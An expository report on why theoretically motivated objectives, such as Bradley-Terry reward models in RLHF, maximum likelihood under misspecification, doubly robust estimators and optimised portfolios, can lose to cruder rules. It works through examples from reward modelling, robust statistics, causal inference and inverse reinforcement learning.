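# When Theoretically Motivated Reward Objectives Lose to Cruder Ones

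## Reward objectives, the guarantees behind them and three sources of error

A reward objective is the rule a machine learning system uses to learn what to reward, or to turn rewards into changes to a model's parameters. Researchers derive some of these rules from explicit assumptions about how people choose between answers, or how labels go wrong, and prove that the rule recovers the right reward if those assumptions are true. Even with such a proof, a rule often fails to beat a cruder one on the same data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, proved a convergence theorem for the standard way of learning rewards from comparisons, then found across more than 12,000 runs that a plain classifier generally did better.

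In this report, a *principled objective* is derived from stated assumptions and has a guarantee if those assumptions hold. A *cruder objective* ignores structure that the principled one models, or accepts some bias by design. These terms don't describe how well an objective works.

### From judgements to training updates

After a large language model has learned from a great deal of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one), developers train it further. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic recipe of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgements of its responses and fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy,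 to produce responses that score highly.

The judgements take several forms. In a comparison, an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that people often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer. An outcome score applies to a whole response, usually marking it right or wrong, and an outcome reward model learns to predict that score. Step scores apply to the individual steps of a worked solution, and a process reward model learns to predict them. The main reason to pay for step labels is that outcome labels don't detect faulty reasoning behind a correct answer.

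For outcome and step scores the usual loss is the cross-entropy

$$-\,[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,],$$

where $p$ is the model's predicted probability that the answer or step is correct and $y$ is the label. A hard label is 0 or 1. A soft label is a fraction in between, such as 0.7 for a step that the labeller thinks is probably sound.

In mathematics and programming, a verifier, such as a program that checks the final answer or runs the code against tests, can replace the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Liu and colleagues note that the rewards are then less noisy, but successes may be rare, so the statistical difficulty shifts to finding any.

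Developers use the resulting scores in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates $N$ responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to update the policy's parameters $\theta$. Each sampled response $y$ to a prompt $x$ receives an advantage $A$, which measures how much better it did than expected, and the update moves $\theta$ along $A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy produces that response. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because training for high scores may lead the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

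GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method much used with verifiers, computes the advantage from a group of $G$ responses to one prompt:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and one answer in eight is correct. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four of the eight are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers get the same reward. Lambert describes this as a bias with some merit, since a lone success on a hard problem may be a valuable signal.

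### The Bradley-Terry model

Learning from comparisons requires some link between scores and choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which others have since applied to sports teams and chatbots. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference:

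$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. To fit a reward model, developers minimise the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices, which for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

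When the model scores one response in a pair one unit above the other, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other. The slope of the loss has magnitude 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a label that contradicts the current scores has about 2.7 times as much influence on them as one that agrees. This is desirable when the contradicting label is correct and harmful when it is a mistake. DPO (direct preference optimization) applies the same likelihood to the language model itself, without a separate reward model.

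Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions about annotators that yields this formula. Every response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and picks the response with the larger total. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution and is drawn anew for each comparison. A Gaussian difference would instead give the Thurstone model of 1927. Nobody has a strong reason to think that human disagreement is logistic in particular, but the two curves are similar enough that this is probably the least worrying of the assumptions. The assumption that each response has a single fixed utility is much stronger.

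### Conditional guarantees

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. It is *unbiased* if its average over repeated datasets equals the true value at every sample size. It is *consistent* if it converges on the true value as the dataset grows without limit. It is *efficient* if it attains the lowest variance that an unbiased estimator can have. None of these properties guarantees an estimate close to the true value on a particular dataset. An estimator's mean squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, so an unbiased estimator with a variance of 4 has a larger error (4) than an estimator with a bias of 1 and a variance of 1 (2).

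If the Bradley-Terry model is true, and the set of comparisons links the items well enough, maximum likelihood has good credentials. Liu and colleagues give the standard result for a fixed set of items with true scores $\theta^*$:

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\;\to\;N\big(0,\,I(\theta^*)^{-1}\big).$$

The error of the estimate $\hat\theta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. It also depends on the Fisher information $I$, which measures how much information each comparison provides. For a single pair, $I$ is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.197 at a gap of 1. The estimated gap would have a standard error of 0.23 after a hundred independent comparisons of that pair, and 0.023 after ten thousand.

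Reward modelling uses the same formula but is further from this ideal. Annotators typically compare a given response with one other response, once, so the reward model has to infer scores from features of the text. Sun and colleagues' theorem for this case needs more assumptions: a smooth true reward, comparisons whose outcomes are rarely near-certain, a sparse network with bounded weights, and training that gets close to the best possible fit. The error then goes to zero, but the bound used in the proof falls roughly as $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ for moderate settings of its smoothness constants, where $d$ is the number of features. With 4,096 features, the size that Liu and colleagues list for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, a hundredfold increase in data lowers that factor by about 0.2%. This worst-case bound may greatly overstate the error on real data, but consistency of this kind is still little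 help in predicting which of two losses will do better on 40,000 comparisons.

Other guarantees depend on quantities that have to be estimated. *CleanRM* (2026) adjusts the reward-model loss for wrong labels and proves that the adjusted loss equals, on average, the loss on correct labels if the formula uses the true error rates. In practice, the method uses estimates. A method is *misspecified* when the data come from a process outside the family of processes the method assumes. The proof then no longer applies, though the method may still work.

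### Misspecification, variance and target mismatch

When a principled objective does badly, the error can come from a false model, too little data, or fitting something other than what the task needs. These sources have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

More data does not remove the error caused by misspecification. Lecture notes from Stanford University give the general result that, under a wrong model, maximum likelihood converges to the member of the assumed family closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. That member may still be a poor fit. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three responses, in which the pooled annotators prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the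 first, each with probability 2/3. This cycle can arise even when each annotator is consistent, since three annotators who rank the responses 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 produce these majorities.

No set of scores can fit these cyclic preferences. A preference of 2/3 requires a score gap of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so the three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but the gaps around a cycle always add up to zero. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair. Its loss exceeds the lowest achievable by about 0.057 per comparison, and even a million more labels would not reduce this excess.

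A larger network doesn't always help either. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss exactly into two terms, neither of which comes from sampling. The first is the information lost when different responses have the same internal features, and the second is the loss from forcing inconsistent preferences onto a single scale. Richer features reduce the first term but expose more preference cycles. On synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

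Estimator variance is how much an estimate changes from one sample of data to another, and more data removes it. The two errors trade off against each other. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) derives an error bound in which enlarging the fitted family of functions lowers one term and raises another, while adding labels lowers the second. An objective that models more of the world usually has more to estimate, so with limited labels it can lose to a simpler rule even if its assumptions are true. Extra data must also be independent to give its full benefit. Ranking nine responses to one prompt yields 36 pairs, but Lambert reports that the reward model for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, overfit when its developers shuffled such pairs into the dataset as if they were unrelated.

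Target mismatch arises when a reward model is fitted to a different quantity from the one its later use requires. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so any increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same winner. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that the Bradley-Terry loss, which aims at accurate probabilities, may be solving a harder problem than necessary. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give GRPO advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the top score becomes 10, the ranking is unchanged, but the middle response's advantage falls to −0.59 and training will discourage it.

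Mismatch also appears when a reward model is accurate on average but wrong about rare outputs that optimisation tends to select. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) analyses a policy that produces bad outputs with a small total probability $\epsilon$. The learned reward favours these outputs by a margin $\gamma$, although the true reward penalises them. The mean squared error on the policy's ordinary outputs is $\epsilon(1+\gamma)^2$, which is 0.0225 for $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.5$ and would pass most checks. But best-of-N sampling picks a bad output whenever the sample contains one, which happens 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500. More labels would eventually expose the error, but collecting them can take many samples. In the paper's experiment on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with $\epsilon$ near 0.03, collecting every answer label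 took more than 14,000 draws from the original model, compared with about 450 under a sampling scheme designed for the purpose.

Label noise, meaning recorded judgements or rewards that differ from the intended ones, can contribute to all of these errors. If a fifth of comparison labels flip at random, a true preference probability of 0.73, which corresponds to a score gap of 1, appears in the data as 0.64, which corresponds to a gap of 0.57. A gap of 2 appears as 0.99, less than twice as much, so the noisy data no longer fit the Bradley-Terry formula even if the clean data did. The noise also raises variance. At a gap of 1, an estimator that uses the exact flip rate still needs about 3.3 times as many comparisons for the same precision. Random flips don't change the order of the responses, so they harm best-of-N sampling only through the variance. Patterned errors are worse because, if annotators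 favour long answers regardless of quality, even a model that fits their choices perfectly is fitted to the wrong target.

### What counts as losing

A test of two objectives needs the same data, the same starting model, comparable tuning effort and a stated measure of success. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) keeps the model, data, optimizer and learning-rate schedule fixed while varying the loss. One experiment compared 20 versions of DPO, including plain DPO, on grade-school mathematics problems, using 1.5-billion-parameter models and five random seeds per version. After correction for multiple tests, no variant significantly beat plain DPO, and one, SimPO, did significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points.

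This does not show that the variants are equivalent. The best of them finished 4.1 points ahead with a p-value of 0.013, against a corrected threshold of 0.0026, and five seeds are too few to settle a difference of that size. The variants also shared the same settings, and a single learning rate may suit some losses better than others. The ranking changes with model size, as SimPO trailed plain DPO by about ten points at 1.5 billion parameters but led it by two at 7 billion. The gaps also depend on the task, since a spread of 19.3 points among five methods on the grade-school problems shrank to 0.54 on a harder mathematics benchmark. A finding that one objective loses to another therefore applies only to the model size and task tested, until someone shows that it holds more widely.

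The choice of measure matters as much. Sun and colleagues scored each reward model by the quality of the response it picked out of 500, using a stronger reward model in place of human judges. Ranking the reward models by held-out accuracy, or by the policies trained with them, might have given a different order. They also simulated the annotators with the logistic formula, so the Bradley-Terry assumption about noisy choices was true by construction, and a violation of it cannot explain why the Bradley-Terry objective lost in these experiments. A tie also counts against the principled objective when that objective needs something the cruder one doesn't, such as known error rates, extra labels or more computation.

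## Optimal estimators that lose when their assumptions fail slightly

Statisticians found the same reversal long before reward modelling, in problems simple enough to work out exactly, such as measuring the spread of a set of numbers. The standard deviation averages the squared distances from the mean and takes the square root. The mean deviation averages the distances from the centre. Ronald Fisher showed in 1920 that for strictly normal data the mean deviation is only 88% as efficient, so it needs 100 observations to match the precision the standard deviation gets from 88. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had already noticed in 1914 that the mean deviation could do better in practice. Fisher's calculation was correct, and in 1960 John Tukey explained how Eddington could also be right.

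### Tukey's contaminated normal distribution

Tukey supposed that most observations come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, while a small fraction $e$ come from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation 3. The population standard deviation is then $\sqrt{1+8e}$ and the population mean deviation is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,(1+2e)$. Since these are different quantities, a fair comparison divides each estimator's variance by the square of what it estimates. With the large-sample variances that Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, give for this mixture, the efficiency of the mean deviation relative to the standard deviation is

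$$\mathrm{RE}(e)=\frac{\tfrac14\left[\dfrac{3(1+80e)}{(1+8e)^2}-1\right]}{\dfrac{\pi(1+8e)}{2(1+2e)^2}-1}.$$

The numerator is the relative variance of the standard deviation (times the sample size), and the denominator is that of the mean deviation. Values above 1 favour the mean deviation.

| Contaminated fraction $e$ | Standard deviation | Mean deviation | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
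| 0 | 0.500 | 0.571 | 0.88 |
| 0.002 | 0.593 | 0.583 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.907 | 0.631 | 1.44 |
| 0.05 | 1.663 | 0.817 | 2.03 |

Two unusual observations in a thousand are enough to reverse the ranking because of the term $80e$. The precision of the standard deviation depends on the average fourth power of the observations, and an observation from the wider distribution contributes $3^4=81$ times as much to that average as an ordinary one. The precision of the mean deviation depends only on squares, to which such an observation contributes 9 times as much.

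Gerstenberger and Vogel put the exact crossing at $e=0.00175$, well below Tukey's figure of 0.008. They also studied a third measure, Gini's mean difference, which averages the distances between all pairs of observations. It is 98% as efficient as the standard deviation on normal data and overtakes it at $e=0.0003$, so an estimator can protect against contamination without losing the equivalent of 12% of the data.

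Nobody would notice contamination this slight by looking at the data. At $e=0.002$, a sample of 1,000 contains on average two observations from the wider distribution. An average of only 0.6 of these lie more than three units from the centre, compared with 2.7 of the ordinary observations. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, considers this Tukey's decisive point. Analysts will catch gross departures from normality, so the practical danger comes from what Tukey called "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality".

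### How far one observation can move an estimate

Tukey's example uses one particular kind of contamination. Peter Huber's 1964 model, which Loh sets out in lecture notes on robust statistics, lets the contaminating distribution be anything at all. An estimator then needs some protection against a bad observation wherever it falls. Frank Hampel supplied the standard tool for measuring that protection, the influence function. Take an estimator $T$ and a distribution $F$, mix in a tiny proportion $\epsilon$ of observations that all equal $x$, and see how fast the estimate moves:

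$$\mathrm{IF}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{T\big((1-\epsilon)F+\epsilon\Delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\epsilon},$$

where $\Delta_x$ puts all its probability on $x$. Adding one observation at $x$ to a sample of $n$ moves the estimate by roughly $\mathrm{IF}(x)/n$.

For standard normal data, the influence function of the standard deviation is $(x^2-1)/2$, and that of the mean deviation, rescaled to estimate the same quantity, is $1.253|x|-1$. An observation at 3 has an influence of 4.0 on the standard deviation and 2.8 on the mean deviation. At 10, the influences are 49.5 and 11.5, so in a sample of 1,000, a single value of 10 raises the standard deviation by about 5% and the mean deviation by about 1%. Neither function has an upper limit, so an extreme enough observation can ruin either estimate, though it must be more extreme to ruin the mean deviation.

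Bounding the influence costs some efficiency under the ideal model, and the proof is short for estimates of the centre of a normal distribution with variance 1. In large samples the variance of an estimator is $E[\mathrm{IF}(X)^2]/n$. An estimator that moves one for one with the data must satisfy $E[\mathrm{IF}(X)\,X]=1$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

$$1\le E[\mathrm{IF}(X)^2]\;E[X^2]=E[\mathrm{IF}(X)^2],$$

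with equality only if $\mathrm{IF}(x)=x$. That is the influence function of the sample mean, and it has no bound. Any estimator that limits the influence of extreme observations must therefore have a larger variance on perfectly normal data.

An estimator can limit the influence of outliers and lose little efficiency on normal data. Huber's estimator treats observations near the centre as the mean does, but counts any observation more than $k$ units away as if it were exactly $k$ away. With $k=1.345$ and a known scale, no observation has an influence above 1.64, and the variance on normal data is $1.053/n$ instead of $1/n$, an efficiency of 95%. If a tenth of the data come from Tukey's wider distribution, the variance is $1.30/n$, against $1.80/n for the mean. The two variances are equal when just under 1% of the data are contaminated. Hampel's survey *Robust Estimation* (1973) gives similar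 figures for the 6% trimmed mean, an even simpler rule that discards the extreme observations and averages the rest. Its efficiency stays above about 95% for contamination from zero to 10%, while the mean's falls to about 70%. The same reasoning applies to reward-model losses, whose slope determines how far one mislabelled comparison can move the scores.

According to Huber, Tukey thought ordinary users could regard all efficiencies between 90% and 100% as nearly the same. On that view, the last 5% of efficiency, which the optimality theorem guarantees, is a poor reason to accept an estimator that bad data can shift without limit.

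### What maximum likelihood finds under a wrong model

The standard deviation owes its efficiency to maximum likelihood, since it is (apart from a negligible correction) the maximum likelihood estimate of a normal distribution's scale. The lecture notes from Stanford University show why the method finds the closest member of the assumed family when the model is wrong. For data from a distribution $g$ and an assumed family $f_\theta$,

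$$E_g[\log f_\theta(X)]=E_g[\log g(X)]-D_{KL}(g\,\|\,f_\theta).$$

With enough data, the average log-likelihood approaches the left-hand side. The first term on the right doesn't involve $\theta$, so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the divergence. White (1982) treats the general case in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. When the model is wrong, the estimate still converges to a definite value, but that value may not be the one the analyst wants.

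Suppose an analyst fits a normal distribution to Tukey's mixture with $e=0.1$ to find the interval that contains the middle half of the data. The closest normal distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence has the same variance as the mixture, 1.8, and hence a standard deviation of 1.34. Its middle half runs from −0.90 to 0.90, but that interval contains 59% of the data. The true middle half runs from −0.73 to 0.73, which a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.08 would match. Maximum likelihood gives the wider distribution because the narrower one assigns very low probability to the occasional extreme observation, and this greatly reduces the log-likelihood. Yet the extreme observations hardly matter for locating the middle half of the data.

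White also showed that the usual tests and standard errors fail under misspecification. Under the normal model, the estimated standard deviation has variance $\sigma^2/2n$. At $e=0.1$ the true variance is 3.7 times as large, so the reported standard error is about half what it should be. White replaces the usual formula with $A^{-1}BA^{-1}/n$, where $A$ is the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood and $B$ is the variance of its slope across observations. $A$ and $B$ are equal when the model is correct, and a large difference between them is evidence that it isn't. The new formula gives valid standard errors for the value that the estimate approaches, but doesn't change that value.

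### When a biased estimator wins

When a principled estimator loses through variance alone, a short calculation gives the sample size at which it catches up. Suppose that one estimator is unbiased with variance $v_1/n$, and another has a fixed bias $b$ and a smaller variance $v_2/n$. Their mean squared errors are equal when

$$\frac{v_1}{n}=\frac{v_2}{n}+b^2,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n^*=\frac{v_1-v_2}{b^2}.$$

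With $v_1=25$, $v_2=1$ and $b=0.4$, the two estimators have equal mean squared error at $n=24/0.16=150$. At 50 observations, the error is 0.50 for the unbiased estimator and 0.18 for the biased one. At 1,000, it is 0.025 and 0.161. The error depends on the square of the bias, so halving $b$ to 0.2 moves the crossing to $n=600$. Elo ratings, which give each player a single number, can likewise beat richer preference models on sparse data because their lower variance outweighs their bias.

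Near the crossing, an analyst cannot reliably tell from the data which side of it they are on. At $n=150$ the unbiased estimate has a standard error of 0.41, about the size of the bias. The bias would reach two standard errors only at around 625 observations, well past the point where the unbiased estimator becomes the better one. The analyst therefore has to choose between the two largely from outside knowledge of how big the bias might be.

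If the principled estimator also has a bias $c$ because its model is wrong, the crossing moves to $(v_1-v_2)/(b^2-c^2)$. With $c = 0.3$, the crossing would rise from 150 to 343, and with $c$ at 0.4 or more, the principled estimator would always do worse.

The formula also qualifies Tukey's example. An analyst who wants the standard deviation of the whole mixture, and doesn't know $e$, would multiply the mean deviation by 1.253, the correct factor for normal data. At $e=0.01$ this gives 1.020 in large samples, which is 0.019 below the true value of 1.039. The converted mean deviation has a smaller variance than the sample standard deviation, so despite this bias it has the lower mean squared error up to about 880 observations, based on the large-sample variances. Beyond that, the standard deviation is more accurate. Tukey's comparison divides out the bias and so measures only precision.

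### Equal-weight portfolios against optimised ones

Portfolio choice is a well-known case with real data. In the standard theory, an investor who cares about the mean and variance of returns should hold risky assets in proportion to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the vector of expected returns above the risk-free rate and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. This rule is optimal if the investor knows $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. In practice, the investor has to estimate them from past returns, and 25 assets require estimates of 25 means and 325 variances and covariances. The crude alternative, called 1/N, divides the money equally among the assets and requires no estimates.

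DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 models on seven datasets of returns, including the basic optimal rule and extensions designed to reduce estimation error. For each month, they estimated the inputs from the preceding 60 or 120 months and recorded the resulting portfolio's return that month. They judged the portfolios by the Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its standard deviation), the risk-free return that an investor would accept instead, and the amount of trading required. None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of these measures.

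They also estimated that, with parameters typical of US shares, the optimal rule and its extensions would need about 3,000 months of data (250 years) to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. The calculation assumes that the market stays the same throughout. The main problem is that average returns are hard to estimate. If an asset's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5%, the estimated mean has a standard error of 0.46 percentage points after 120 months, about as large as a typical average monthly return. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ can then turn small errors in the means into large positions.

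The result prompted a search for rules that do better. Bowei Li lists Tu and Zhou (2011) and Kirby and Ostdiek (2012) among the papers reporting success. Tu and Zhou mixed an optimised portfolio with 1/N, which adds some bias but reduces variance. Kirby and Ostdiek objected that the original design favoured 1/N because it made the optimised portfolios aim for very high returns, which magnified their estimation errors. Their own rules adjust the weights using each asset's volatility and ignore correlations. Both papers make the optimised rule cruder, so they support estimation error as the explanation for the original result but reject the conclusion that 1/N is unbeatable. Li cautions that a rule's success on a few datasets may depend on which ones its inventors chose, and tests 13 such rules on a much larger collection.

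### Doubly robust estimators with two wrong models

Estimation error explains the portfolio results without any false assumption. The opposite case, in which the guarantee itself fails, arises with *doubly robust* estimators. Suppose that researchers want the average of an outcome $y$ in a population, but many people don't report theirs. One approach fits a regression of $y$ on known characteristics among those who respond, predicts $y$ for everyone and averages the predictions. Another estimates each person's propensity $\pi$, the probability of responding, and gives each respondent a weight of $1/\pi$, so that a person who had one chance in ten of responding stands for ten people. A doubly robust estimator combines the two:

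$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_i\hat m_i+\frac1n\sum_i\frac{t_i}{\hat\pi_i}\,(y_i-\hat m_i).$$

Here $\hat m_i$ is the regression prediction and $t_i$ is 1 for respondents and 0 for others. The estimator is consistent if either model is correct. If the regression model is right, the errors $y_i-\hat m_i$ average out to zero whatever the weights. If the propensity model is right, the weighted errors estimate the regression's bias, and the second term removes it.

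Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, tested what happens when both models are somewhat wrong. They simulated a population in which half the people respond. The mean outcome is 200 among respondents and 220 among the rest, or 210 overall. The outcome and the propensity depend simply on four hidden variables, but the analyst sees only nonlinear transformations of them. The resulting models are wrong but look respectable. In one sample of 200, the regression explained 81% of the variance and the usual checks revealed no obvious problem.

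Over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people, regression alone had a root mean squared error of 1.72, while the doubly robust formula above had one of 157. The formula's median error was also much worse, 5.32 against 1.15, so a few extreme samples don't account for the whole difference. Kang and Schafer tried several other doubly robust estimators, and none beat regression alone. The best, which added indicators for five propensity groups to the regression, had a root mean squared error of 2.10, and the worst, which added $1/\hat\pi$ as a predictor, had one of about 230,000.

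Most of the error comes from small propensities. Tan (2007), in a *Comment*, notes that estimating a propensity of 0.01 as 0.001 is an error of only 0.009 but makes the weight ten times too large. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in another *Comment*, repeated the simulation and found a sample in which one person's weight was estimated as 17,068 instead of 38.7. The doubly robust estimate of the mean in that sample was −2,213.

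James Robins, who helped develop these estimators, and his co-authors disputed what the simulation implied. They pointed out that Robins and Wang had warned in 2000 that highly variable weights could make regression preferable. They also argued that regression had won through luck or "cherry-picking", because a wrong line happened to extrapolate well to people who didn't respond. To show this, they swapped the respondents and non-respondents in the same population. With both models wrong, regression now lost to every doubly robust estimator they tried. The table gives root mean squared errors for samples of 1,000, with the last column computed from the mean squared errors they report.

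| Estimator | Only regression wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong, roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | 1.72 | 1.72 | 5.16 |
| Weighting alone | 1.81 | 12.10 | 3.97 |
| Doubly robust formula above | 1.75 | 157.21 | 3.40 |
| Doubly robust, regression fitted with weights | 1.35 | 3.33 | 3.14 |

The first column shows that the guarantee has some value when its condition holds, although even there the formula above does no better than regression. Fitting the regression with weights is the safer way to obtain double robustness in this example. It is the best of the four estimators in two columns and does not fail badly in the third.

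Robins and colleagues also proved that no unbiased estimator can be guaranteed to stay within the range of the observed outcomes. For example, the mean of a yes-or-no outcome must lie between 0 and 1. But one estimated propensity in their samples of 1,000 was below 1/17,000, and a simple weighted estimate would exceed 17 if that person's answer were yes. They recommended giving up unbiasedness when the weights vary this much.

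In their *Rejoinder* (2007), Kang and Schafer denied picking the example to favour regression. They had fixed its main features in advance to resemble a study of dieting among adolescents, and had expected the doubly robust methods to win. They also corrected the explanation for regression's success. The linear model was visibly wrong, predicting too low in the middle and too high at the extremes, but these errors nearly cancelled among the non-respondents. The errors followed a similar pattern among respondents, so the propensity weights had little information for correcting the estimate and moved it in the wrong direction. After the swap, the errors no longer cancelled.

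Other commentators built examples in which regression fails. Ridgeway and McCaffrey (2007), in their *Comment*, added an interaction between variables, and the doubly robust estimators then clearly beat a regression that omitted it. Kang and Schafer answered that the interaction was highly significant in every sample they examined, and that including it removed nearly all the bias. They replied similarly to Robins and colleagues. In the swapped design, a plot of the regression's errors against the estimated propensity shows the problem. Adding a flexible function of the propensity to the regression cut its root mean squared error from 5.16 to 2.77, lower than that of any doubly robust estimator in that test.

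That repair is fair if analysts make such checks, and less so if they apply a default method without checking. It also depends on having enough respondents in the region where the model fails. Tan warns that a regression has to extrapolate to the kinds of people who rarely respond, and ordinary checks cannot detect an error there because the outcomes are missing. Large weights at least make the uncertainty visible. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in their *Comment*, proposed a compromise that uses weights where propensities are moderate and regression predictions where they are small, and Kang and Schafer welcomed it.

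## Learning rewards from a wrong model of the person

Kang and Schafer could repair their regression because they could check it against the respondents' answers. A system that infers what a person wants from what the person does has no such check, because nobody observes the reward itself. The standard form of this problem is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). The learner observes a person's actions, estimates their policy (how likely they are to take each action in each state of the world) and searches for a reward function that would explain that policy.

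Inferring a person's rewards from their actions requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how actions follow from rewards. A chess player who gives away a queen may want to lose or may have missed the threat, and the move alone isn't enough to tell which. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough in general either.

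Most work in IRL uses one of three behavioural models. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward a person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Under *optimality*, the person always takes an action with the highest $Q^*$. Under *Boltzmann rationality*, the person takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, so better actions are more likely and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the actions' values. Under *maximum causal entropy*, the person maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight $\alpha$, for the randomness of their own choices. This resembles Boltzmann rationality, except that the person accounts for their own future randomness when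 planning.

### Literal and pedagogic robots

People who know that a robot is learning from them may act differently from people who are just pursuing a goal. Suppose a robot wants to know whether walking on the grass is allowed, and sees someone take the pavement. A *literal* person takes any good route, so uses the grass half the time when it is allowed. A *pedagogic* person wants to inform the robot, so always uses the grass when it is allowed. A robot that starts with even odds will put the probability that grass is allowed at one third if it assumes the person is literal, and at zero if it assumes the person is pedagogic. If the person is actually literal, the second robot has become certain on weak evidence. The opposite mistake only leaves a robot less sure than it could be.

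Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse in general. Let $H_0$ be the literal human and $R_0$ the literal robot, which responds to $H_0$ as well as possible. The pedagogic human $H_1$ does at least as well with $R_0$ as the literal human does, and the pedagogic robot $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$. If $U$ is a payoff that human and robot share, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference, then

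$$U(H_0,R_1)\le U(H_0,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_1).$$

The first inequality holds because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, the second because $H_1$ does at least as well as $H_0$ when paired with $R_0$, and the third because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$. The ranking holds for any task with a shared payoff. It makes the literal robot the safer choice in the worst case, but not necessarily the better choice on average. If the four payoffs were 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, the pedagogic robot would score 0.15 more than the literal robot with each pedagogic person and 0.20 less with each literal one, so it would do better on average if more than 57% of people were pedagogic.

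Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Each person moved through small grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. In half the conditions, people were told only to score points. In the other half, they also knew that a learner would watch their moves and that they would receive a bonus based on the learner's score. The literal robot assumed Boltzmann-rational behaviour. The pedagogic robot assumed that people also valued raising the literal robot's belief in the true reward. Ho and colleagues had chosen the parameters of this second model to match these same people.

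As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with pedagogic people. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, and there the theory predicts the opposite. That difference was not statistically significant, so the cautious reading is a tie. Even a tie is disappointing, because the pedagogic robot used a more elaborate model that researchers had fitted to these people. The pedagogic robot did do better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

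Part of the explanation is that some people asked to teach don't. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the literal condition, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. The rest must come from people behaving in ways that neither model describes, and the literal robot was less sensitive to that too.

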